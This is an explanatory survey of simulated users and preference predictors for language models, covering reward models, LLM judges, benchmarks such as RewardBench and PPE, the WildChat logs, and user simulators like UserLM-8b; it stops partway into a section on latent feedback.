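# Simulated users that predict human preferences, and their use in evaluating language models

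## What is a simulated user, and which people does it stand in for?

A simulated user is a model that plays the person in a conversation with an AI assistant. It may write the messages a person would send, judge the assistant's answers, or do both. Companies that build assistants such as ChatGPT use simulated users to test new versions and, increasingly, to train them. The practice grew out of work on telephone dialogue systems in the 2000s, and it spread after 2023, once researchers could use general-purpose language models as simulated users.

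Suppose a developer wants to know whether people prefer the current version of an assistant or a candidate to replace it. A test with an answer key will show whether the candidate is better at arithmetic, but to find out whether people prefer its cover letters, the developer has to ask them.

The simplest way to find out which of two versions of a model people prefer is to pay people to compare them. Both versions answer the same requests, and raters pick the better answer to each without knowing which version wrote it. The share of comparisons that a version wins is its win rate. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, paid crowdworkers a median of $21 an hour, and judging one model on 805 requests cost $242. With 805 comparisons, a win rate near 50% is still uncertain by almost two percentage points either way, which is too uncertain to distinguish two versions that people like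 about equally. Training an assistant on human preferences takes far more data. The 2026 text of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the cost of doing it well at hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions.

Developers can also learn what people prefer from public votes. On Arena, a website that began as a research project at UC Berkeley in 2023, visitors see two anonymous answers side by side and vote for the better one. They have cast more than 10 million votes (Constantin, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, 2026). Arena also sells AI companies detailed analyses drawn from its community of voters, and by June 2026 that service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year.

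Finally, the developer can give the candidate to a random group of real users and see how they respond, which engineers call an A/B test. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this with AI characters that chat with people on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In seven-day tests, seven of eight new models raised Meta's measures of engagement. The eighth did not, which Meta learned from people who had been talking to it. Engagement is also not quite what our developer wanted to know, since someone may keep talking because the assistant is good company or because it still has not fixed the problem.

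Experiments on people are hard to repeat, even with unlimited money. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (Balog and Zhai, 2024) gives three reasons. People do a task differently the second time, through learning or fatigue, so each round needs new recruits. A live service has a limited number of users to experiment on. And a version built after a comparison has ended cannot be added to it. With a simulated user, a developer can start the same conversation from the same point a thousand times and change one thing.

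### The rater and the user

People in these experiments serve as raters or users. A rater judges finished answers to questions someone else asked and has no use for the answers. A user has a goal, writes the messages, runs into the assistant's mistakes, and may give up. For example, if the request is to repair a program, the rater sees two tidy pieces of code, while the user pastes one of them in and gets an error.

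Meta had some annotators read a logged conversation and judge the last reply, while others chatted with the character themselves and judged its replies after every turn. The second group was closer to being users, though they were still at work and had a description of the character in front of them. Ordinary users are less helpful. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flipping the Dialogue* that people rarely state everything they want at the start. Because typing takes effort, they send short, oddly phrased messages and fill in the rest as they go. When they finish, they typically leave without telling the assistant how it did.

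A simulated rater is a model that gives only the rater's verdict. The broader term "automated judge" covers any model whose score or choice replaces a human verdict, including models not built specifically to imitate people.

A full simulated user both writes the user's turns in a conversation and rates the assistant, and it can do one well without doing the other well. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) treats these as separate roles, interactor and evaluator. It compares 31 language models with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an assistant handles customer-service requests. The models fell short in both roles, pushing back less than people did as interactors and often giving higher ratings as evaluators.

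Developers also can't usually tell from users' messages whether they were satisfied. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to label 238,636 turns in which real users responded to an assistant. It labeled 14% as criticism and just over 1% as praise. The remaining 85% were neutral, mostly follow-up questions and changes of topic. The exact shares are uncertain because a model assigned the labels, but even a simulator that reproduced all of these messages would usually leave a developer unsure whether the user was satisfied.

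In their 2024 book, Balog and Zhai describe the general problem as predicting the action a user would take next, given a task, a system, a description of that user and the history of the interaction so far. In a conversation with an assistant, the task becomes the intent, a short description, hidden from the assistant, of what the simulated user wants. The description of the user becomes the persona, which covers traits such as background, manner and patience. A developer can supply both, one, or neither.

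### Prompting and training

Assistants and simulated users are now both language models. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. It writes by drawing one fragment at a time from these probabilities and adding it to the text. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are typically billions of adjustable numbers. A first round of training on an enormous body of text produces a base model, which can plausibly continue any document. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which adjusts the weights step by step to make those examples more probable. Fine-tuning on helpful replies turns a base model into an assistant.

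Reinforcement learning can train a model without examples of the right answer. The model makes an attempt, the attempt receives a score, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of attempts more likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. People cannot score attempts that quickly, so developers who want an assistant to learn from human preferences need a model of those preferences. If the assistant is to practise whole conversations, they also need a person or program to play the user.

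A prompted simulator is an existing assistant model instructed to behave like a user. It is quick to make and requires no data about users. A trained simulator is a model whose weights a developer has adjusted on records of real users or raters. Naous and colleagues compared the two kinds in a 2025 paper. Their prompted simulators included OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they instructed to spread information over several turns, keep messages short and make occasional typing errors. Their trained simulator, UserLM-8b, was a base model that they fine-tuned on the human side of real conversations.

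"Flipping the Dialogue" argues that a good assistant makes a poor simulated user, because its fine-tuning rewarded thorough, cooperative, well-organised text. On a set of coding and mathematics conversations, GPT-4o scored 74.6% as the assistant when a prompted simulator played the user, and 57.4% when the user was UserLM-8b, a model trained to write as users do. The lower score isn't necessarily more accurate, since a simulator that wrote gibberish would lower it further. But a 17-point difference with the same assistant is large enough that a score from a simulated user means little unless the simulator is known.

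### From comparisons to scores

Raters find it easier to choose between two answers than to put a number on one, so much of the human data consists of pairwise comparisons. Training and ranking, on the other hand, need numbers. The usual bridge is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each answer a score r, and let the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between the two scores:

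P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a 50% win rate, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Conversely, a 55% win rate corresponds to a gap of only 0.2. The scores have no natural zero, since adding ten to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. A reward model is a model that developers train on human comparisons to give such a score to any answer, including answers no person has seen. *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts the Bradley-Terry formula among the foundations of user simulation. This is reasonable, because the formula is a very simple model of a person choosing.

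The formula's simplicity limits what it can represent. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the formula requires them to prefer A to C 88% of the time. Real raters may not fit this pattern, because they may prefer A to B for its brevity, B to C for its accuracy, and C to A for its tone. The formula also gives the same 73% whether every rater wavers between two similar answers or 73% of raters firmly want one and the rest firmly want the other. That difference matters to a developer choosing a single assistant for everybody. *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies the textbook on human feedback, lists what goes into the formula's one number: helpfulness, honesty, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and even the interface in which the annotator made the choice.

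### WildChat

Training a simulator of users rather than raters requires records of people using an assistant. Companies hold many such records but mostly keep them private. Much of the public research therefore relies on one collection, which Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) describe in *WildChat*. They put two free chatbots, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Visitors needed no account but had to agree to the collection and release of their conversations. This produced 1,039,785 public conversations in 68 languages, from 204,736 internet addresses, between April 2023 and May 2024. About 41% of the conversations go beyond a single exchange. The release contains transcripts, times, approximate locations and browser details, but no ratings.

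A simulator trained on WildChat stands in for the particular group of people whose conversations are in that dataset. About 22% of the conversations came from the United States, 16% from Russia and 10% from China. In a sample of 1,000 English conversations, 62% opened with a request for help with writing, mostly creative, compared with 7% for coding and 6% for mathematics, the two subjects of the test on which UserLM-8b made such a difference. More than a tenth of user messages were flagged as toxic by at least one of two automatic filters.

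Researchers then narrow the group further by filtering the conversations. For their 2026 simulators, Naous and colleagues removed conversations that failed a toxicity filter, then those not in English, then the many that repeated stock prompts. This left 135,901 conversations, about 13% of the original set. Each step is sensible, but together they remove everyone who wrote in Russian or Chinese and a large share of the people who were testing the chatbot's limits.

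The chat logs are also getting old. A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but its later months contain huge unexplained spikes in daily traffic. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, dropped everything from September 2024 onward for that reason. Simulators built on these logs in late 2026 imitate people who were using assistants several generations old and may since have learned to ask for different things.

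### Earlier simulators

Engineers simulated users well before they could use language models to do it. In the 2000s, the builders of spoken dialogue systems, which found restaurants or booked flights over the telephone, needed more calls than volunteers could make, so they wrote programs to play the caller. Each program had a goal, such as finding a cheap restaurant in a certain district, and chose each move from a short list: state a preference, confirm, correct, or hang up. Some programs followed hand-written rules, and others chose moves according to probabilities estimated from recorded calls. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, note that a researcher could read and adjust the rules or probabilities in the simpler models, an advantage that large neural networks lack. The weakness of these programs was that they could select "correct the system" but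 could not write the muddled, half-finished sentence a real person would use to do so.

AlpacaFarm, published in 2023, replaced crowdworkers with 13 simulated raters to make it cheaper to test methods of training on human preferences. Dubois and colleagues made the raters by giving different prompts to several commercial language models. The simulated raters agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, while a further crowdworker agreed with that majority 66% of the time. The price per thousand comparisons fell from $300 to $12. The group ranked its training methods and several existing models twice, once with simulated raters throughout and once with people. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical order. The win rates matched less well. GPT-4 won 79% of its comparisons when simulated raters judged them and 70% when people did.

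Those 13 raters stood in for 16 crowdworkers, whom the researchers had picked from 34 because their choices matched the researchers' own more than 70% of the time. A crowdworker disagreed with the majority of three about 35% of the time, while GPT-4's verdicts from a single prompt differed from their own majority only 10% of the time. To reproduce the crowdworkers' variation, Dubois and colleagues used the whole pool of raters and, when producing training data, reversed a quarter of the verdicts at random. They did not adjust any weights to make the raters more like the crowdworkers, relying instead on the choice of models, the wording of the prompts and the added noise. The resemblance extended only to short exchanges of one request and one answer.

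## How is a model trained to predict which answer people will prefer?

A developer can adjust a model's weights until its predictions fit thousands of choices made by a particular group of raters. The result is usually a reward model. AlpacaFarm relied on prompts instead.

### One comparison, step by step

The developer first collects comparisons, each containing a request, two answers and a record of which answer a person chose. *RRC* (2026), which trains reward models in several ways, uses HelpSteer3, a public set of 40,500 comparisons.

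Next, the developer takes an existing language model and replaces its last layer. That layer normally gives a probability for every possible next word fragment, and the new one gives a single number. Its weights start out random, so the first scores mean nothing. For each comparison, the training program scores the chosen answer, scores the rejected answer with the same model, and computes a loss, which measures how bad the prediction was:

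loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here σ is the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability. The loss is therefore the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the person chose. It is 0.69 when the model gives each answer a probability of one half, close to zero when it gives the chosen answer a probability near 1, and large when that probability is near 0.

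Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a shirt and prefers a two-line answer to a full page. The model scores the short answer 0.2 and the long one 0.7. The gap is −0.5, so the model gives the short answer a 38% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.97. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is −(1 − 0.38), or −0.62, so raising the short answer's score or lowering the long one's reduces the loss. If the program moves each score by half of 0.62, the short answer rises to 0.51 and the long one falls to 0.39. The short answer's chance is now 53%, and the loss is 0.63. If the short answer had started three points ahead, the slope would have been only −0.05, and the same rule would have barely moved the scores.

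The program changes the scores by adjusting the model's weights. Every answer is scored with the same weights, so this update also raises the scores of other short answers about laundry, and perhaps of short answers in general. This is how a reward model can score answers that nobody has rated, but it also means that a few people's preferences about removing wine stains can lead the model to favour short answers on other subjects. Real updates are much smaller than the one above and average over many comparisons. *RRC* used 256 comparisons per update, so one pass through HelpSteer3 took about 160 updates. Developers have usually stopped after one pass to keep the model from memorising its examples, but Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that eight of their 18 best reward models had been trained for two passes.

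Training on more comparisons usually helps, but people can't supply them fast enough. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes eight reward models trained on 26 million curated comparisons. People checked quality, and language models working under human guidance made it possible to curate so many. Some of the best public predictors of human choices have therefore been trained partly on other models' predictions of those choices.

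### Judges that write before they choose

Instead of using a reward model, which gives a score without reasons, a developer can have a language model read the request and both answers, write a comparison, and then give a verdict. Any capable assistant can attempt this without extra training. Many developers ask only for the verdict. For example, *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) gives the prompt it used for pairs from Arena. The prompt describes the job as building a leaderboard, and its instructions are to pick the output that is best "from a human perspective" and answer with a single letter, using C for a tie.

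These judges are known to have position bias, which means the verdict may change when the two answers swap places. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), in which a model picks the better of two websites, runs every comparison in both orders and averages the accuracy.

The wording of the prompt also affects how accurate a model's predictions are. Search companies tune their engines using labels for whether a document is useful for a given search, but hired labellers can only guess what the searcher wanted. For *Large Language Models Can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (2024), a Microsoft team gathered careful feedback from real searchers and used it to select a language model and a prompt whose labels agreed with that feedback. The model could then label documents in bulk, as accurately as human labellers, and its labels were as useful for finding the best search systems and the hardest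 queries. But its accuracy changed unpredictably when the team paraphrased the prompt, so a developer who rewords a prompt has to check the labels against feedback from real searchers again.

*JudgeProfile* (2026) reweights off-the-shelf judges to steer their subjective preferences, which goes further than choosing a prompt. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations with assistants, this raised the judge Kimi-K3's accuracy in predicting human verdicts from 72.8% to 81.2%. The benefit depends heavily on the data. Kimi-K3's accuracy rose by 0.3 points on WebGPT, where people compared answers researched on the web, and the accuracy of another judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, fell by two points on the rating set HelpSteer2.

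Training can also improve how a model reasons before it gives a verdict. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on two of Meta's Llama models. The model writes several attempts at the same judgment, each ending in a verdict. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if its verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely. To counter position bias, the model gets a further reward only if it is right with the two answers in both orders. Without being told how to reason, the model learned to list criteria, write its own reference answer and go back over the two candidates.

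J1's 22,000 training pairs contain no human choices, however. For 17,000 of them, a model produced the worse answer by distorting a request from WildChat and answering the distorted version. The other 5,000 each contain a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. The larger J1 model improved from 65.7% to 72.9% at picking correct answers but only from 65.9% to 66.3% at predicting Arena votes, so thinking harder about which answer is right evidently does little to help predict which one a visitor will vote for.

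A judge can also learn from people directly. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) trains one to predict how annotators compare two responses by an AI agent that handles private information. The judge writes a short line of reasoning, says whether each response leaks anything, and gives a preference between −2 and +2. Its reward depends on how well its leak judgments and preference match the annotators' labels and average vote. *RRC* uses the comments that HelpSteer3's annotators wrote alongside their choices as examples of the reasoning a judge should produce.

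*Interaction-as-a-Judge* describes a trade-off between using an off-the-shelf judge and training a reward model. An off-the-shelf judge has the abilities of the strongest available model and needs no training data. With enough comparisons from the same kind of task, a trained reward model can be more accurate, and it costs less to run. The lower cost matters a great deal to a developer scoring millions of answers during training.

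### How often the predictions match people's choices

*RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used test for reward models, paired a good answer with a bad one in chat, reasoning and safety. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One half of PPE uses real votes from 16,038 Arena comparisons by 6,120 people, covering 20 assistants and more than 121 languages. A predictor's accuracy on this half is the share of votes it predicts correctly, excluding ties, so guessing gives 50%. The other half tests whether a predictor picks correct answers to questions with known solutions.

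The best result on the votes in 2024 was 68.6%, from a combination of several off-the-shelf judges. The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, reached 66.6%. GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5% with one prompt and 62.8% with another. That gap is larger than the gap between GPT-4o-mini and the full GPT-4o when both used the better prompt.

Frick and colleagues then tested whether these percentages predict how people rank models trained with the reward models. They trained nine copies of a small Llama model, each on the preferences of a different reward model, and put them on Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes. Accuracy on the preference set predicted the copies' ranking better than any other measure they tried. Scores on the original *RewardBench* correlated negatively with the ranking.

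*RewardBench 2*, published in 2025, is harder. It has 1,865 requests, about 70% of them unreleased messages from WildChat users. For most requests, the predictor must find the one good answer among four, so random guessing would score 25%. The requests test factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and obeying exact instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". A few requests, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, have several equally good answers, and a good predictor should score all of them above every wrong answer without strongly favouring one. In the results that Malik and colleagues report, an 8-billion-weight Skywork model leads with 84.1%, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5%, but it scores only 66.3% on exact instructions.

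Most of the right answers in *RewardBench 2* come from programs, language models and manual checks. A high score therefore shows that a predictor favours sound answers, which isn't the same as predicting what people choose. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists results on both tests, some of which are below.

| Predictor | Kind | RewardBench 2 (%) | PPE votes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
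| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | reward model | 78.2 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | reward model | 76.7 | 64.2 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | reward model that predicts a range of scores | 76.7 | 52.3 |
| GPT-4o | off-the-shelf judge | 64.9 | 67.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | off-the-shelf judge | 64.7 | 67.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | trained judge that reasons | 64.4 | 64.7 |

QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores 12 points higher than GPT-4o on *RewardBench 2* but predicts Arena votes little better than chance. The right-hand column is the relevant one for a developer who wants a simulated rater.

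The judges in the table are old by the standards of late 2026, but newer ones have not been much better at predicting human choices. Before reweighting, the five 2026 judges in *JudgeProfile* scored between 58% and 61% on SHP, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, and between 69% and 70% on WebGPT. Because five different models scored so similarly, the limit probably lies in the data. People disagree with one another, which caps the accuracy of any predictor.

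Tests of reward models have become more specialised. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) covers preferences between legal answers, *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) covers long research reports, and *RMGAP* (2026) tests how well reward models generalise across diverse preferences.

A reward model that scores well on a test may still work poorly for training. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 candidate answers to questions from standard tests, and the quality of the picks correlated strongly (0.87) with the models' *RewardBench 2* scores. When they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, higher scores mostly stopped going with better results once a reward model was reasonably good. High-scoring reward models often failed to help at all if they were built on a different base model from the assistant.

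### What averaging loses

Suppose 60% of raters always want short answers and 40% always want long ones. If the training data doesn't identify the raters, the loss is lowest when the model gives the short answer a 60% chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.4. If the developer then has the assistant produce several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, everyone gets a short answer, including the 40% who want long ones. The reward model predicts 60% of these raters' choices correctly, which is the best possible for a model that gives each answer a single score. A model that also received each rater's identity could predict every choice correctly.

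Annotators often disagree about how good an answer is. Wang and colleagues found that annotators took opposite sides in 46% of cases in MultiPref, where several annotators judge each pair of answers. In HelpSteer2, where annotators rate single answers from 0 to 4, about a quarter of answers received both low and high ratings for helpfulness.

Wang and colleagues' own reward model gives a spread of possible scores for each answer instead of one. It refines random numbers into 32 sampled scores, which may cluster around two separate values if people are likely to disagree. The scores fell into separate groups 63% of the time on answers that received both low and high human ratings, and 38% of the time on answers whose ratings were close together, so separate groups are a real but imperfect sign of disagreement. The spread is still useful for deciding which comparisons to leave to people. When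 the researchers set aside the 30% of helpfulness comparisons about which the model was least certain, its accuracy on the rest rose from 81% to 88%.

### Predicting one person at a time

A spread of scores can show a developer that people will disagree, but not who will be on which side. For this reason, *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) models every annotator separately. It uses 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280.

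The method comes from film recommendation. The model combines numerical summaries of the comment, the annotator, and each group the annotator belongs to, such as an age band or political affiliation. It can predict how a particular annotator would rate a comment that no annotator has seen. Its predictions were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that gives everyone the same prediction. A version that used only people's groups was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from modelling individuals. The standard model was also much worse for some groups than others, with average errors of 1.12 points for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators. Individual modelling reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62.

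The developer then chooses the makeup of a jury, for instance six women and six men. The program draws many such juries from the annotators, predicts every vote and reports the median jury's decision. When Gordon and colleagues asked online moderators to design juries, the results differed from the standard model's on 14% of comments. Someone still has to decide who sits on the jury, but this method makes the choice explicit.

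*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) splits each user's past comparisons of an assistant's answers into two groups, infers the user's preferences from one group, and predicts their choices in the other. The general approach is to learn a few scoring scales that everyone shares, then give each person their own weights on them. For example, on a scale for brevity, raters who like short answers might have a weight of +1 and the others −1. If 60% of raters are in the first group, the average weight is +0.2, so a single model trained on everyone's choices mildly favours short answers for everybody. Once the shared scale has been learned, the model has to estimate only one number for a new rater.

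Fitting a model to one person requires a record of that person's choices, and most people leave very little. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) could compare its method with reward models fitted to individual users on only one of its three families of data, because in the others each request came from a different person with no recorded preferences. *PerSPL* (2026) tries to get more from a handful of comparisons per user. It trains a model on them, uses that model to predict how the same user would judge a shared pool of unlabelled answers, and trains again on the real and predicted labels together. The risk is that an early mistake about a user is treated as evidence in later training.

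A personalised model can easily fail to learn anything specific to its user. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) tests for this by predicting a user's unseen choices with that user's own settings, then with the settings of another user picked at random. If the other user's settings predict the choices just as well, the personalisation has added nothing.

General-purpose reward models do poorly when the right answer depends on the person. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in each of the three domains. Larger models were not reliably better. A reward model with 7 billion weights beat a 20-billion-weight model from the same family in every domain.

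### Predicting the vote from the question

People's preferences also vary with what they asked. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* that database queries make up 0.6% of Arena's traffic, so Arena would need to collect around a million votes in total to produce a stable ranking for those queries alone. Their model predicts a separate ranking for every request by reading the request and giving each of 130 assistants a score, without seeing any answers. The chance that one assistant beats another is again σ of the difference between their scores. The model is trained on up to 1.5 million Arena votes, with the same kind of loss as a reward model.

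On 41,507 unseen votes, this predicted people's choices better than the ordinary leaderboard did, and its improvement over the leaderboard was several times as large as the leaderboard's improvement over guessing. To test the predictions in use, Frick and colleagues built a router, a program that sends each request to the assistant with the highest predicted score. In January 2025 the best version took first place on Arena with 1,389 points. The strongest single assistant available to it had 1,364.

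A developer can also estimate which assistant suits a customer by averaging predicted win rates over the requests in that customer's history. In tests, 100 to 250 requests were enough to come close to a ranking based on real votes. This gives a kind of personalisation without asking the customer to compare answers, but it captures only what they ask about, so two people who send the same requests get the same ranking even if one likes short answers and the other long ones. The model has scores only for assistants that already have votes, so a developer with a new candidate needs a reward model or a judge that evaluates its answers directly.

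## How is a model trained to write what a user would say next?

Unlike a simulated rater, which chooses between existing answers, a model that plays the user has to write the opening request, respond to the assistant, and stop at a sensible point. The quickest way to get such a model is to prompt an assistant to play the user. The prompts in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) are typical. They contain the user's goal, the conversation so far, and an instruction to write the next message or, if the goal is satisfied, a fixed keyword. Longer versions also describe the user's demographics and writing style.

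An assistant told to play a user still tends to write like an assistant. The scoring instructions in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) list common faults, such as asking "How can I help?", writing polished messages when the user is terse, and packing several follow-ups into one message. *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* gives the example of a model that plays a beginner in linear algebra but immediately understands any explanation. A tutor tested on this model would appear to succeed even if its explanations were bad.

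In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous and colleagues tested how well models stay in the user's role, and GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, even though it is the better assistant. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. A real user who asked because they didn't know couldn't have given one, but GPT-4o did in 61% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 20%. In another test, the assistant suggested a different topic, and GPT-4o abandoned its original question 29% of the time, compared with 11% for GPT-4o-mini.

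### Flipping the dialogue

When developers fine-tune an assistant, the model learns to produce the assistant's replies from the person's messages. Naous and colleagues swapped these roles to train UserLM-8b. Suppose someone asks for a cover letter, receives one, writes "shorter", receives another and leaves. This conversation yields three training examples. In the first, the model is given only the person's intent and must predict the request. In the second, it is given the intent, the request and the first letter, and must predict "shorter". In the third, it is given the intent and the whole conversation, and must predict a special marker that means the user has left.

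If u stands for the user's messages and a for the assistant's, the loss for a conversation with K user messages is

loss = −Σ log P(u_t | intent, u_1, a_1, …, u_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), for t = 1 to K + 1

where the last u is the end marker. The assistant's words appear only as context, so the model gains nothing by learning to predict them.

Chat logs do not include intents, so Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o read each conversation and write one. A developer needs the intent to choose what the simulated user will talk about, but if it contains every detail, the simulator just repeats it. The researchers therefore used a summary of the user's overall goal that leaves out the specifics, which the simulator has to invent.

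The conversations came from the English part of WildChat. Many were near-copies made from templates, and one template appeared in 81,196 conversations. After removing these, the researchers split the rest by user so that nobody's conversations were in both the training and test data. This left 343,951 conversations for training, or about a million examples. Training the 8-billion-weight model took 227 hours on four graphics processors, which is modest for the field.

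### How well UserLM predicts and imitates users

The usual measure of how well a language model predicts text is perplexity. For a text of N word fragments x_1 to x_N, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}))

Suppose a real message has three fragments, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. Their product is 0.001, the cube root of that is 0.1, and the perplexity is the inverse, 10. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely fragments, and a lower perplexity would mean it had predicted the message better.

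Naous and colleagues measured perplexity on PRISM, a set of 8,011 conversations from different people that UserLM had not been trained on. Given the intent, a short description of the user's goal, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4, compared with 36.3 for a Llama assistant of the same size. Without the intent, UserLM-8b's perplexity was 14.9, about twice as high.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts one message at a time, given the real conversation before it. A simulator in use continues from its own earlier messages, so small oddities can build up. The researchers therefore also tested messages the models wrote themselves.

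| Test | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in vocabulary between opening messages (%) | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Ending where the real user ended (F1, 0 to 100) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Likelihood of human authorship, according to the detector Pangram (%) | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Staying in the user's role (%) | 38.9 | 94.0 | – |
| Keeping to the original question (%) | 71.0 | 94.7 | – |

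F1 is high only if a model finds most of the real endings and rarely stops too soon. GPT-4o almost never stopped, although it had instructions for how to do so.

A stronger assistant was also a worse starting point for training. When Naous and colleagues fine-tuned Llama assistants on the same user messages, the 8-billion-weight version reached a perplexity of 27.25, worse than the 18.45 of the 1-billion-weight version. Starting from base models gave lower perplexity at both sizes, and the larger base model did better than the smaller one on every test. They hypothesize that assistants are worse starting points because they learn from a lot of machine-written text that is unlike anything users write. The simulator trained from the 8-billion-weight assistant kept to its original question 97.8% of the time and stayed in the user's role 95.5% of the time, both slightly more often than UserLM-8b,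 though Pangram's score for its writing was only 57%.

These results make it plausible that GPT-4o's fall from 74.6% to 57.4%, when UserLM-8b replaced a prompted simulator, reflects difficulties that real users would cause. But some of the fall probably comes from the set-up. UserLM-8b's unfiltered messages weren't good enough for the experiment, so the researchers barred it from opening with "I", "You" or "Here", discarded messages that repeated earlier ones, and did not let it end the conversation. They also discarded every message longer than 25 words, because longer ones tended to reveal the whole problem at once. UserLM-8b conveyed about 76% of the information in the tasks, compared with 85% when GPT-4o played the user, so the assistant may have failed some tasks because they were never fully described. UserLM-8b also often added demands of its own, such as a particular name for a function.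 No people attempted the same 65 tasks, so nobody knows which score is closer to what GPT-4o would achieve with real users.

### The case for base models

Kang (2026), in the UC Berkeley doctoral dissertation *User Simulation via Language Models*, goes further in favoring base models. Researchers have often reported that language models imitate people badly. Kang argues that much of this failure comes from telling assistant models to play users, and that base models are the right choice because they have learned from the writing of hundreds of millions of people.

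Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, express the idea as a formula. Let c be the conversation so far, u the next message, and z everything about the speaker that the text doesn't state, such as personality, mood and beliefs:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

The probability of a message is the average probability that each possible speaker would write it, weighted by p(z | c), the probability of speaker z given the conversation c. A base model learns to approximate this average because its training text came from many speakers. Training the model as an assistant gives it one consistent voice, which in effect concentrates p(z | c) on a single helpful personality.

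Kang and colleagues compared base models with the assistants built from them on five collections of conversations, including WildChat and Reddit. If a model's messages are distributed like human messages, it should assign human messages about the same probability as its own. The base models came close to this, but the assistants assigned their own messages much higher probability than human ones.

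A model that was equally vague about both kinds of message would also pass this test. Kang and colleagues conclude that base models also predict users more accurately, but the results in *Flipping the Dialogue* suggest the opposite. On WildChat, with the intent supplied, the Llama base model with 8 billion weights had a perplexity of 48.1 without further training, while the assistant version had 21.4. The results may differ because each group formatted the conversation differently, which matters a lot to a model that has never been fine-tuned on chats. This disagreement doesn't affect the finding that base models were the better starting point for training UserLM.

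Base models also drift off topic and away from what the person wanted. Kang and colleagues address this with a "tandem" of two models, in which the base model writes several candidate messages and an assistant model picks the one that fits the conversation best. The assistant can't edit the message, because that would bring back its own writing style. This combination had the best overall accuracy and diversity in their experiments, but it requires generating several messages for every one used.

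### Rewarding the meaning of a reply

Supervised training rewards a model for predicting the exact words a person typed, although the person might have worded the same thought differently. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HUMANLM*, argue that a model trained this way picks up habits such as using emojis but often takes the opposite side from the person it imitates. They use reinforcement learning to reward the model for getting the person's state of mind right.

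They divide that state into six dimensions: belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and communication style. Suppose a real reader responded to news of a wildfire with a sarcastic attack on the government. During training, the program picks one dimension, perhaps stance, and the model writes several guesses at it. An automated judge with access to the real comment compares the guesses and scores each from 0 to 1. On other training examples, the model reasons about the reader and writes a full comment, which the judge scores on how well it covers the real comment's main points. Scoring the dimensions separately helps because a comment with the right emotion but the wrong stance could otherwise get the same reward as one with the right stance but the wrong emotion.

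The simulators in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* produce a hidden assessment of the assistant as well as the user's next message.

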